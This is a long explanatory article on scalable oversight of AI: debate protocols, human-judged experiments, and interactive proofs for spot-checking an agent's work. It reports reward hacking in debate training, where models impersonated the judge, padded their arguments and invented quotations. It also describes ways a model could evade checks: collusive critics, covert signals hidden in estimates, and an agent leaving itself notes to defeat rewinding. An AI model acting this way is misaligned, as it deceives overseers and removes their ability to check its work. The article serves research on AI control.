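To show that Bob can do this in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice's strategy can detect a pattern in the estimator's errors, they adjust the probabilities to remove it. They prove that this must stop after a limited number of adjustments. Alice then cannot, on average, tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, and Bob needs a limited multiple of her computing power.

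The multiple can still be enormous, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Nobody can carry out the adjustments either, since each one requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one.

An honest Alice wins for a different reason. If the main claim is true and Bob calls it false, Bob must eventually either move towards the truth or face a human verdict while still wrong. Because later rounds count for more, Alice's gain at that point outweighs all earlier losses. Bob can avoid this only by being slightly wrong about every subclaim instead of very wrong about any. Whether that works depends on how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors.

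### Which true arguments lose

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the combined answer must be wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose that a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a different 17 were wrong each time, each study would have about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error can overturn it, and ρ is 50. If all 99 must be right, as with the steps of a mathematical proof, ρ is 99.

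Stability helps only honest provers. A false claim loses on average whether or not the argument for it is stable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. It rejects a true claim only when Alice has no stable argument for it, for example when she has only long proofs or narrow majorities.

This is a serious restriction for the coding agent's overseers. The claim "none of these million actions was bad" is true only if a million subclaims are all true, so ρ is a million. Splitting the log in half twenty times doesn't help, because ρ is then 2 at each level and these factors multiply to 2^20, or about a million. Prover-estimator debate is better suited to a claim like "this function works", if Alice can support it with so many tests that no single one matters much.

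Researchers do not yet know how often important claims have stable arguments. For the 2025 version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but a judge may struggle to tell whether the evidence is independent. In a comment on their essay, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation, because it excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a large amount of uncertain evidence.

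The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who had joined the paper, found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim alone.

### The average question and the single question

The corrected theorem gives a lower bound on Alice's average accuracy over a distribution of questions. It assumes that, on nearly all the questions, Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim. It also assumes that training has reached an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays close to the best reply. Under these assumptions, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If ε is 0.01, that probability is above 95 per cent.

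Among a million questions from that distribution, 50,000 answers could therefore be wrong, and they could be the 50,000 that matter most. The outcome of any one debate is only loosely related to the truth. A stricter tolerance requires much more computing power for Bob, which in the proof grows with (ρ^(*d*+1)/ε)², where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 170 billion, before multiplying by the factor for the number of subclaims.

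*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every question. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more to the conclusion. After *d* levels of this, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

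If Alice's main claim is false, enough of the subclaims must be false to change the conclusion, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, Alice is caught with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, and repeating the debate raises the chance. This holds for each false claim, whatever Alice does, and the only randomness is in Bob's choices. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the earlier theorem requires Bob's strategy to be adapted to a particular Alice.

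Suppose that every claim rests on 99 others and that the argument is three levels deep, so that there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of catching a false main claim takes about 3 · ρ³ debates, each ending in one human judgement:

| What each claim needs | Limit on ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 4 | 192 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 375,000 |
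| All 99 | 99 | 2.9 million |

In the last case, it would be cheaper to have people judge every claim at the bottom.

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. The procedure amounts to a weighted random sample of the argument, similar to importance sampling, with weights that come from the argument's structure instead of from past failures. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. Any checker that is usually right must ask on the order of ρ^*d* questions when the argument has sensitivity ρ at every level.

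This limit counts both the questions that reach a person and Bob's own attempts to predict what people would say. It doesn't apply to an opponent who can find the flaw another way, such as the code reviewer who noticed that the library was the wrong version. For rare bad actions, debate's advantage over sampling depends on having such an opponent.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Older theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but in general they fail when the work depends on an oracle such as human judgement, so theorists added a second prover to debate the first. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, at least one of which must be truthful. They develop proofs that need only one prover for some of the same tasks.

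The rewards give a debater a reason to expose any flaw it knows about, but if neither debater notices a flaw, the judge will hear no objection to it and accept the work. Two copies of one model probably share many blind spots, much as Kohli's nine graders did. The October 2026 protocol is less exposed to this problem because Bob only calculates sensitivities and picks at random, which ordinary software could do in simple cases.

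Unequal ability is a problem for debate even if Bob is honest. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the prover-estimator theorem assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power. Irving thinks two similar models nearly meet this assumption if Bob can also read Alice's reasoning, but expects a much stronger Alice to make arguments Bob cannot answer.

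The theorems also describe where training should end, but real training may end elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a well-prepared opponent. They add that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. That reward may be hard to measure, because with ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of the largest amount at stake in the final round.

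Finally, the judge has to be right about the bottom-level claims. The protocol of October 2026 treats a single lost debate as proof that Alice's claim is false. If people misjudge 1 per cent of the bottom-level claims at random, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 192 debates about 85 per cent of the time. The overseers would have to compare how often claims lose instead, and a false claim might lose as few as 1 debate in 64, which is not much more than the 1 in 100 that an honest Alice would lose through misjudgement.

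Repeated judgements can average out random mistakes but not a shared bias. Irving describes debate as a quick way to find the conclusion people would reach if they worked through the entire argument. If they are inclined to believe good news about a safety method, for example, they would reach the wrong conclusion even after working through all of it, and a perfectly played debate would produce the same wrong answer sooner.

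## What experiments with debate have found

In experiments with debate, real models and ordinary people take the roles that the theorems give to ideal players. The results depend on why the judge needs help. Some judges could easily answer the question if they saw a text or image that the experimenters hide from them, while others see everything but lack the skill to judge it. The coding agent's overseers have the full log, so their problem is mostly a lack of skill.

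### Early experiments with hidden information

Quanta Magazine recounts that language models were too weak to argue in 2018, so the first experiment was a toy one. Irving and colleagues used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time when the six pixels were chosen in a debate.

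In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Debaters that were better at winning also led judges to the right answer more often.

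In both studies, debate may have helped mainly by showing judges passages that were otherwise hidden from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested debate on maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole question. On those tasks, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone.

### Why consultancy is a weak baseline

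The single adviser in these studies is called a *consultant*, and the procedure *consultancy*. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and they choose the wrong one half the time. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, the judge's accuracy on a two-way question is

½ · *a* + ½ · (1 − *b*).

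If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50 per cent. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one early AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If it did so equally often whether the consultant was right or wrong, it also scored 50 per cent. But a real adviser usually gives the answer it thinks is correct. If the adviser were right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent.

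The effect is visible in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Judges were right in 70 per cent of debates and 60 per cent of consultancies. In consultancies, they were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was told to defend the correct side and 37 per cent when it was told to defend the wrong one. If those two rates had held with a consultant who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, judges would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

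The 37 per cent figure still matters to overseers who fear that a model is lying on purpose. For ordinary mistakes, *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose instead to measure how much better a debater scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge.

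### People judging subjects they don't know

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Reading a debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, and both groups improved by similar amounts. The debaters had reference sources to cite, so part of the gain may again have come from the evidence they cited.

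In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the debaters no private text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were members of the public, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy, with assigned answers, left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

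The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing at random would, on average, have raised their accuracy from 41 to 50 per cent, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than that.

Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined judges' answers by a vote weighted by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85 per cent sure were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the sample, so overseers who trusted only such verdicts would have to settle most disputes some other way.

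AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, a drop too large to be chance.

### AI judges that see the whole task

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the setting closest to code review. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic first declared whether it agreed with the solution, and both sides then argued their case. The baseline was open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

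The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of solutions the judge approved that were correct and the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
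| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before.

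Elasky and colleagues attribute the split in results to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. The researchers say five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but overseers could test both conditions with little effort on labelled cases before relying on debate. They could probably also leave out the rebuttals, which made no measurable difference.

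### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, although the 2018 proposal was for a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after such training, on questions about a text hidden from the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. One copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's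 solution with no critique. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every solution contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the answer key.

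The two-point gain is small, and the published confidence in it is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

Bob also cheated. In early runs with no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the researchers think such exploitation is the default unless the rules prevent it. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply undid much of the damage.

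Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper method to study such training. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated the effect of picking whichever did best with the judge out of 10 or 20, as training would tend to do. On programming and formal maths problems, selecting solutions with no critic produced answers that the judge rated highly but that were more often wrong. Adding a critic reduced the problem. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no significant difference.

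Kenton and colleagues later took a different view, because in their own preliminary runs an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic. Picking the best of 10 or 20 samples applies much weaker optimisation pressure than full training, and Arcadia's 28 problems were too few to reveal a small effect. It is therefore still unclear whether the critic needs training.

### Does the more persuasive side win?

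A debater's reward depends on convincing the judge, so training might produce skilled persuaders instead of honest ones. In one experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and 56 elite human debaters, including four world champions, tried to win people over to positions on British policy. The human debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 12.9.

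The advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and length, it made about 12 and tied with the human champions, who by then had practised against AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

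These results count against consultancy, because an overseer who hears only the AI's side cannot rely on sensing when they are being misled. The results do not show that a liar would win a debate, because no opponent answered the AI and the policy questions had no correct answer for an opponent to defend. Both sides in a debate can be equally persuasive, and what matters is whether the truth then gives one of them an advantage. The findings support word limits, since an opponent cannot rebut 37 claims in 100 words.

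In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. Among 369 judges, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. None of the tricks had a significant effect by itself.

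The design favoured the tricks in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect.

A little evidence points the other way. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. However, it used subjective questions, and a sincere debater can still be wrong. Overall, the experiments support the objection when the judge is weak and the rules are loose. Kenton and colleagues' word limits and rebuttals contained the problem in maths debates, where a judge can check a debater's objection by calculation. Nobody has shown that these measures would work as well on a question such as whether a status report is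 misleading.

### Honest debaters with hidden aims

A debater that never lies can still influence the judge on other matters by choosing which true arguments to make. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the coding agent's latest change is safe, and one has a separate goal of getting the company to drop a supplier. If two true arguments would each win the debate, it can pick the one that makes the supplier look bad. The judge would then reach the right verdict but also form the bad impression of the supplier that the debater intended.

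Holland, Zhu and Xue made this argument in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) and worked out one case mathematically. They used the version of debate in which Alice estimates probabilities, such as the share of people who would call a study flawed, and the judge tolerates small errors. In the simplest case (*K* = 1), the judge rules against Alice only if a disputed estimate appears off by at least 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can therefore nudge every estimate slightly up or down, depending on a fact unrelated to the question. Each nudge reveals very little about that fact, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while Alice still wins.

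As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose having the opposing debater look for errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This makes extra work for the judge and limits only this kind of signal. They ran no experiment, so we don't know how much a trained model could achieve this way. Human experts who write honest reports have the same freedom to select, but overseers may forget about it when a theorem guarantees correct verdicts.

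### Rare, deliberate flaws

None of these experiments measured how often debate catches a rare flaw that a model has planted. Wrong answers were common in all of them, either because experimenters assigned them half the time or because models made honest mistakes on about a quarter of the problems, as in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied both debate and the detection of backdoors in code, but as separate games. It also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, whereas a critic that shared the coder's hidden aim could keep quiet about the flaw.

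Kenton and colleagues came closest when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because right answers won more votes. They call this a mild test and leave for future work misbehaviour that a model has learned rather than been told to show. Another of their results suggests that finding the flaw may not be enough. When they trained Bob with the answer key, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made slow progress at convincing the judge.

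If the coding agent hides a flaw only once in 100,000 actions, waiting for natural examples would take too long, so experimenters would have to plant flaws. If they planted 60 and debate caught them all, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that debate catches at least 95 per cent of flaws of that kind. They would also need to count how often the critic persuades the judge to condemn good work, because even a 1 per cent rate would use up the overseers' entire review budget, as with a grader's false alarms.

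## Spot-checking a computation that an AI claims to have done

Debate can expose a rare flaw only if one side argues for the truth, and a critic that shares the coder's blind spots or hidden aims will not do so. An older method from cryptography needs no opponent. A single untrusted AI system does the work, and the overseers question it in a way that makes a false result very hard to defend.

### Proofs with one untrusted prover

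An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages between a powerful *prover*, which claims a result, and a weak *verifier*, which accepts or rejects it. The exchange must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. It must also be *sound*, meaning that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with some small probability.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Because the prover can't see the coin toss, repeated correct answers make the verifier confident of a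 difference that they cannot see.

Shamir proved in 1992 that one prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. Later protocols are *doubly efficient*, meaning the prover runs in practical time and the verifier does much less work than running the computation would take. Blockchains already use related proof systems.

These results assume that the whole computation has a mathematical description, such as a circuit of logic gates, which the protocol can turn into equations. An oracle, such as a human judge, has no such description. Suppose the coding agent has handled 1,000,000 customer complaints about a program and reports that it resolved most of them, where a complaint counts as resolved if a careful person would say so. The verifier can ask a person about any single complaint, but nobody can write that person's judgement as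 a circuit. Chen and colleagues note that AISI's alignment team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it still holds when the computation can consult an oracle.

### What one false answer can do

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that the verifier has no shortcut for checking some computations with an oracle. Suppose an agent claims that it resolved every complaint when it resolved all but one. It can cheat by pretending that a person judged that complaint resolved and otherwise acting exactly as an honest prover would.

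The agent then sends the same messages that an honest prover would send if the last complaint really had been resolved. Completeness requires the verifier to accept in that case, so the verifier can discover the lie only by asking a person about that particular complaint. If it asks people about 10,000 complaints chosen at random, it will miss the lie 99 times in 100, no matter how it questions the agent about the rest.

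The theorem shows that for some computations, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle must grow in proportion to the length of the computation. This holds even with several rounds of messages, and even if the cheating prover has limited computing power, because this kind of cheating takes hardly more work than honesty. A companion theorem concerns claims that something exists, such as a combination of settings that passes every test. For some such claims, the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than the longest possible piece of evidence, even if the verifier may question the oracle much more often.

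Both proofs use an oracle whose answers are random, so no answer gives a clue about any other. Human judgements are more regular. A person who considers one complaint resolved will usually think the same of a nearly identical one, and a verifier could in principle use such patterns. But a rare bad action may well be an exception to them.

### When a false result needs many false answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations. A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To defend a false result, a prover must therefore give false answers to more than that fraction of the questions. As with random reviews, the chance that *n* random checks miss every false answer is then at most

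(1 − ε)^*n*.

Suppose a computation has a robustness, ε, of 1 per cent, meaning that its result can be wrong only if at least 1 per cent of the answers it relies on are wrong. If the result is wrong, 300 random checks have at most about a 0.05 probability of missing every error, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten billion. By the rule of three, catching an error with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/ε checks.

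For the million complaints, the number of checks depends on how far the agent's claim is from the truth:

| Complaints really resolved | What the agent claims | False answers it needs | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | It resolved most of them | 100,001 | about 30 |
| 490,000 | It resolved most of them | 10,001 | about 300 |
| 499,000 | It resolved most of them | 1,001 | about 3,000 |
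| 999,999 | It resolved all of them | 1 | 950,000 |

The overseers' 10,000 reviews are plenty for the first three claims and nearly useless for the last.

They could also ignore the agent's answers and estimate the share of resolved complaints from their own random sample. But if the true number is 490,000, they would need about 6,800 reviews, instead of 300, to be equally sure of rejecting the claim. Checking the agent's list takes fewer reviews because one false entry is enough to reject a list that the agent can no longer change, while one unresolved complaint is only weak evidence about the majority.

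The verifier must also establish that the agent's answers really lead to the claimed result. For a simple count, ordinary software can add them up again. If the calculation is too long to repeat, Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol works like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question it asked the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Changing any entry later would change the fingerprint.
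3. Using a standard protocol from 1992, it proves that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the result if any answer differs.

With 2/ε checks, a false result passes the last step at most 14 per cent of the time, and more checks reduce this rate.

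Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the agent is investigating a failure and first asks an engineer whether the database or the network caused it, then asks 1,000 more questions about whichever one the engineer named. If the agent lies about the first answer, it can report all the others truthfully and still reach the wrong conclusion. The investigation is not robust, because one false answer in 1,001 can change the result, even if each later conclusion rests on plenty of evidence.

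The prover must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, replace the back-and-forth between prover and verifier with a short proof that the prover updates after every step, which would suit an agent that works for days. A secret key held by the verifier determines the checks. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that if the setup information is short and anybody can predict the checks, a prover can cheat on some robust computations unless the verifier asks a number of questions proportional to the number the computation asks. This is true even when the computation only takes a majority of the answers. In their method, the final result must be robust, and so must each intermediate state that the overseers want to certify.

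### Spreading an error over a whole transcript

Random checks of the oracle's answers do not reveal mistakes in the calculation steps between those answers. If one step in a million is wrong, a verifier who reads 100 steps at random will almost certainly miss it. The prover therefore has to encode its transcript with an *error-correcting code*, which produces a longer text in which a small change to the original changes a large share of the symbols.

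A transcript might consist of the four numbers 2, 5, 1 and 7. Exactly one polynomial of degree 3 or less has these values at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The prover works out its values at positions 1 to 100, doing all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 101 to keep the numbers small. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less can agree at no more than three positions, so if the prover changes the 7 to an 8, at least 97 of the 100 values change. Checking one random position therefore reveals the difference at least 97 per cent of the time.

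Because the verifier has no correct copy to compare against, the protocol turns the rule connecting the steps into an equation between polynomials. The two sides are equal everywhere if every step follows the rule, but differ at most positions if even one step breaks it, so the verifier can expose an error by testing a few random positions. A further test checks that the prover's text is close to a genuine encoding rather than a set of numbers chosen to pass the first test.

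Encoding does not help the verifier detect false oracle answers. If the agent records a person's "no" as "yes" and calculates correctly from there, every equation holds even though the transcript is false. The verifier therefore still has to check a random sample of the answers, and still needs the computation to be robust.

Chen and colleagues describe one exception, in which the oracle has the structure of a low-degree polynomial. False answers then spread as false steps do, and a single question to the oracle is enough even for a fragile computation. Any database can be encoded this way if the verifier can also query the extra positions that the encoding creates. Those positions correspond to no real question, so nobody could ask a person about them.

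### Rewinding the model

These tests are worthless if the prover can make up its encoded text as it answers. When the verifier asks for position 17 and then for position 4,052, a dishonest prover could choose its second answer to fit the first. Sending the whole text in advance would prevent this, but the text is longer than the transcript of the computation itself. Sending a cryptographic fingerprint of the text in advance solves the problem, though it takes some extra computation.

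When the prover is an AI model, the verifier may be able to control the machine it runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to save the model's complete state once the model has fixed its encoded text. The verifier can then, for example, ask for position 17, note the answer, restore the saved state and ask for position 4,052.

The restored model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can depend only on the saved state and the number 4,052. The saved state determines one answer for every position, provided that it includes the source of any random choices the model makes. Together these answers form a single text, as fixed as if the model had written it out before the verifier asked anything. Debaters under cross-examination are restricted in the same way, because no copy has access to the questions the others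 were asked.

The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it relies on no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is exposing such assumptions to closer scrutiny. Rewinding also removes the need to compute fingerprints. When Guan and colleagues adapted an advanced existing proof system to use it, the prover ran about twice as fast.

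The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. A coding agent writes files and sends network requests, so it could leave itself a note about the verifier's earlier questions. The overseers would have to run the agent inside a virtual machine, cut it off from other systems during questioning and restore the entire machine each time. A customer who uses the agent over the internet cannot do this and would have to trust the company that runs it.

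### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs yes or no for whether they look like a given digit. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and output whether a majority of the answers were yes. Guan and colleagues varied the number of oracle queries from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

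A typical computation was about 31 per cent robust, whatever its size. At that level, 76 random checks miss every false answer with probability 0.69^76, which is less than one in a trillion. So the verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the oracle, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 as the computation grew. The largest computations made about 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier.

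The savings in time were smaller. The verifier took 1.9 milliseconds on the largest computations, compared with 16 for running them directly, and it was slower than direct evaluation when there were fewer than about seven million questions. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. That ratio would shrink if the oracle took longer to answer, because in this experiment the computer only looked up each answer in a table it had filled in beforehand.

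The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They picked 50 images for which the smallest computation was at least 12.5 per cent robust, so the results don't show how common robustness is. They also note that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by looking at about as many sets of pixels. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions. These computations did neither. The prover was an ordinary program, and the figures for the work involved don't include the time it would take to save and restore a large AI model before every question.

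### Which real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. For fragile tasks, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Repetition works well when the result depends on one question. If 10,000 people judge whether a new design is easier to use and 65 per cent say no, an agent that reports a majority for yes must have falsified more than 1,500 answers. Checking about 20 answers at random would probably reveal at least one of these.

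Spot-checking works badly when the result depends on many questions that all matter. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which must be right, and 101 people judge each one. The agent can reverse the verdict on a step by falsifying 51 of the 10,100 judgements, so the computation is only about 0.5 per cent robust. Finding a false answer would take about 590 checks, whereas asking one person about each step would take 100. The extra judgements protect the result against honest mistakes, but they don't reduce the number of checks needed to catch a lie. That number falls only if the conclusion itself rests on many separate pieces of evidence, as in the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires.

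Some of the tasks that motivate this research look fragile for the same reason. Chen and colleagues' main example is a long legal contract, which one bad clause can ruin. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records to decide which laws the company has broken, and the answer might depend on a single email.

Random spot checks can test claims about the coding agent's typical behaviour, but they are unlikely to catch a rare exception. Suppose the agent labels each of its million actions as good or bad and claims that fewer than 1 per cent are bad. If the true figure is 2 per cent, it must have mislabelled more than 10,000 actions, and 300 random reviews will probably catch at least one. If it plants a single flaw and claims that no actions are bad, only one label is false, and 300 random reviews will almost certainly miss it.

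Even for a robust task, the protocols assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People don't always do so, and overseers would have to tolerate a few mismatches, as they would in debate. This works if the computation's robustness is much higher than people's error rate. If people misjudge 1 per cent of the questions and the computation is 10 per cent robust, overseers could make 100 checks and reject the result after five mismatches. They would then reject an honest result about 0.3 per cent of the time and accept a false one less than 3 per cent of the time.

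The verifier also needs a step-by-step description of the computation, such as "ask a person about each complaint and count the answers". An instruction like "find the best way to fix this program" gives a goal but not the steps. Nobody knows how to describe some tasks step by step, and Chen and colleagues list these tasks as an open problem.

### Signed answers for fragile tasks

Overseers can check a fragile computation with little work if the agent cannot invent the oracle's answers. Goldwasser and Kalai, and independently Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, have the oracle digitally sign each question and answer. The agent then proves that it has a validly signed answer to every question and that these answers lead to its result. In Goldwasser and Kalai's version, the verifier doesn't need to consult the oracle, and anybody can check the proof.

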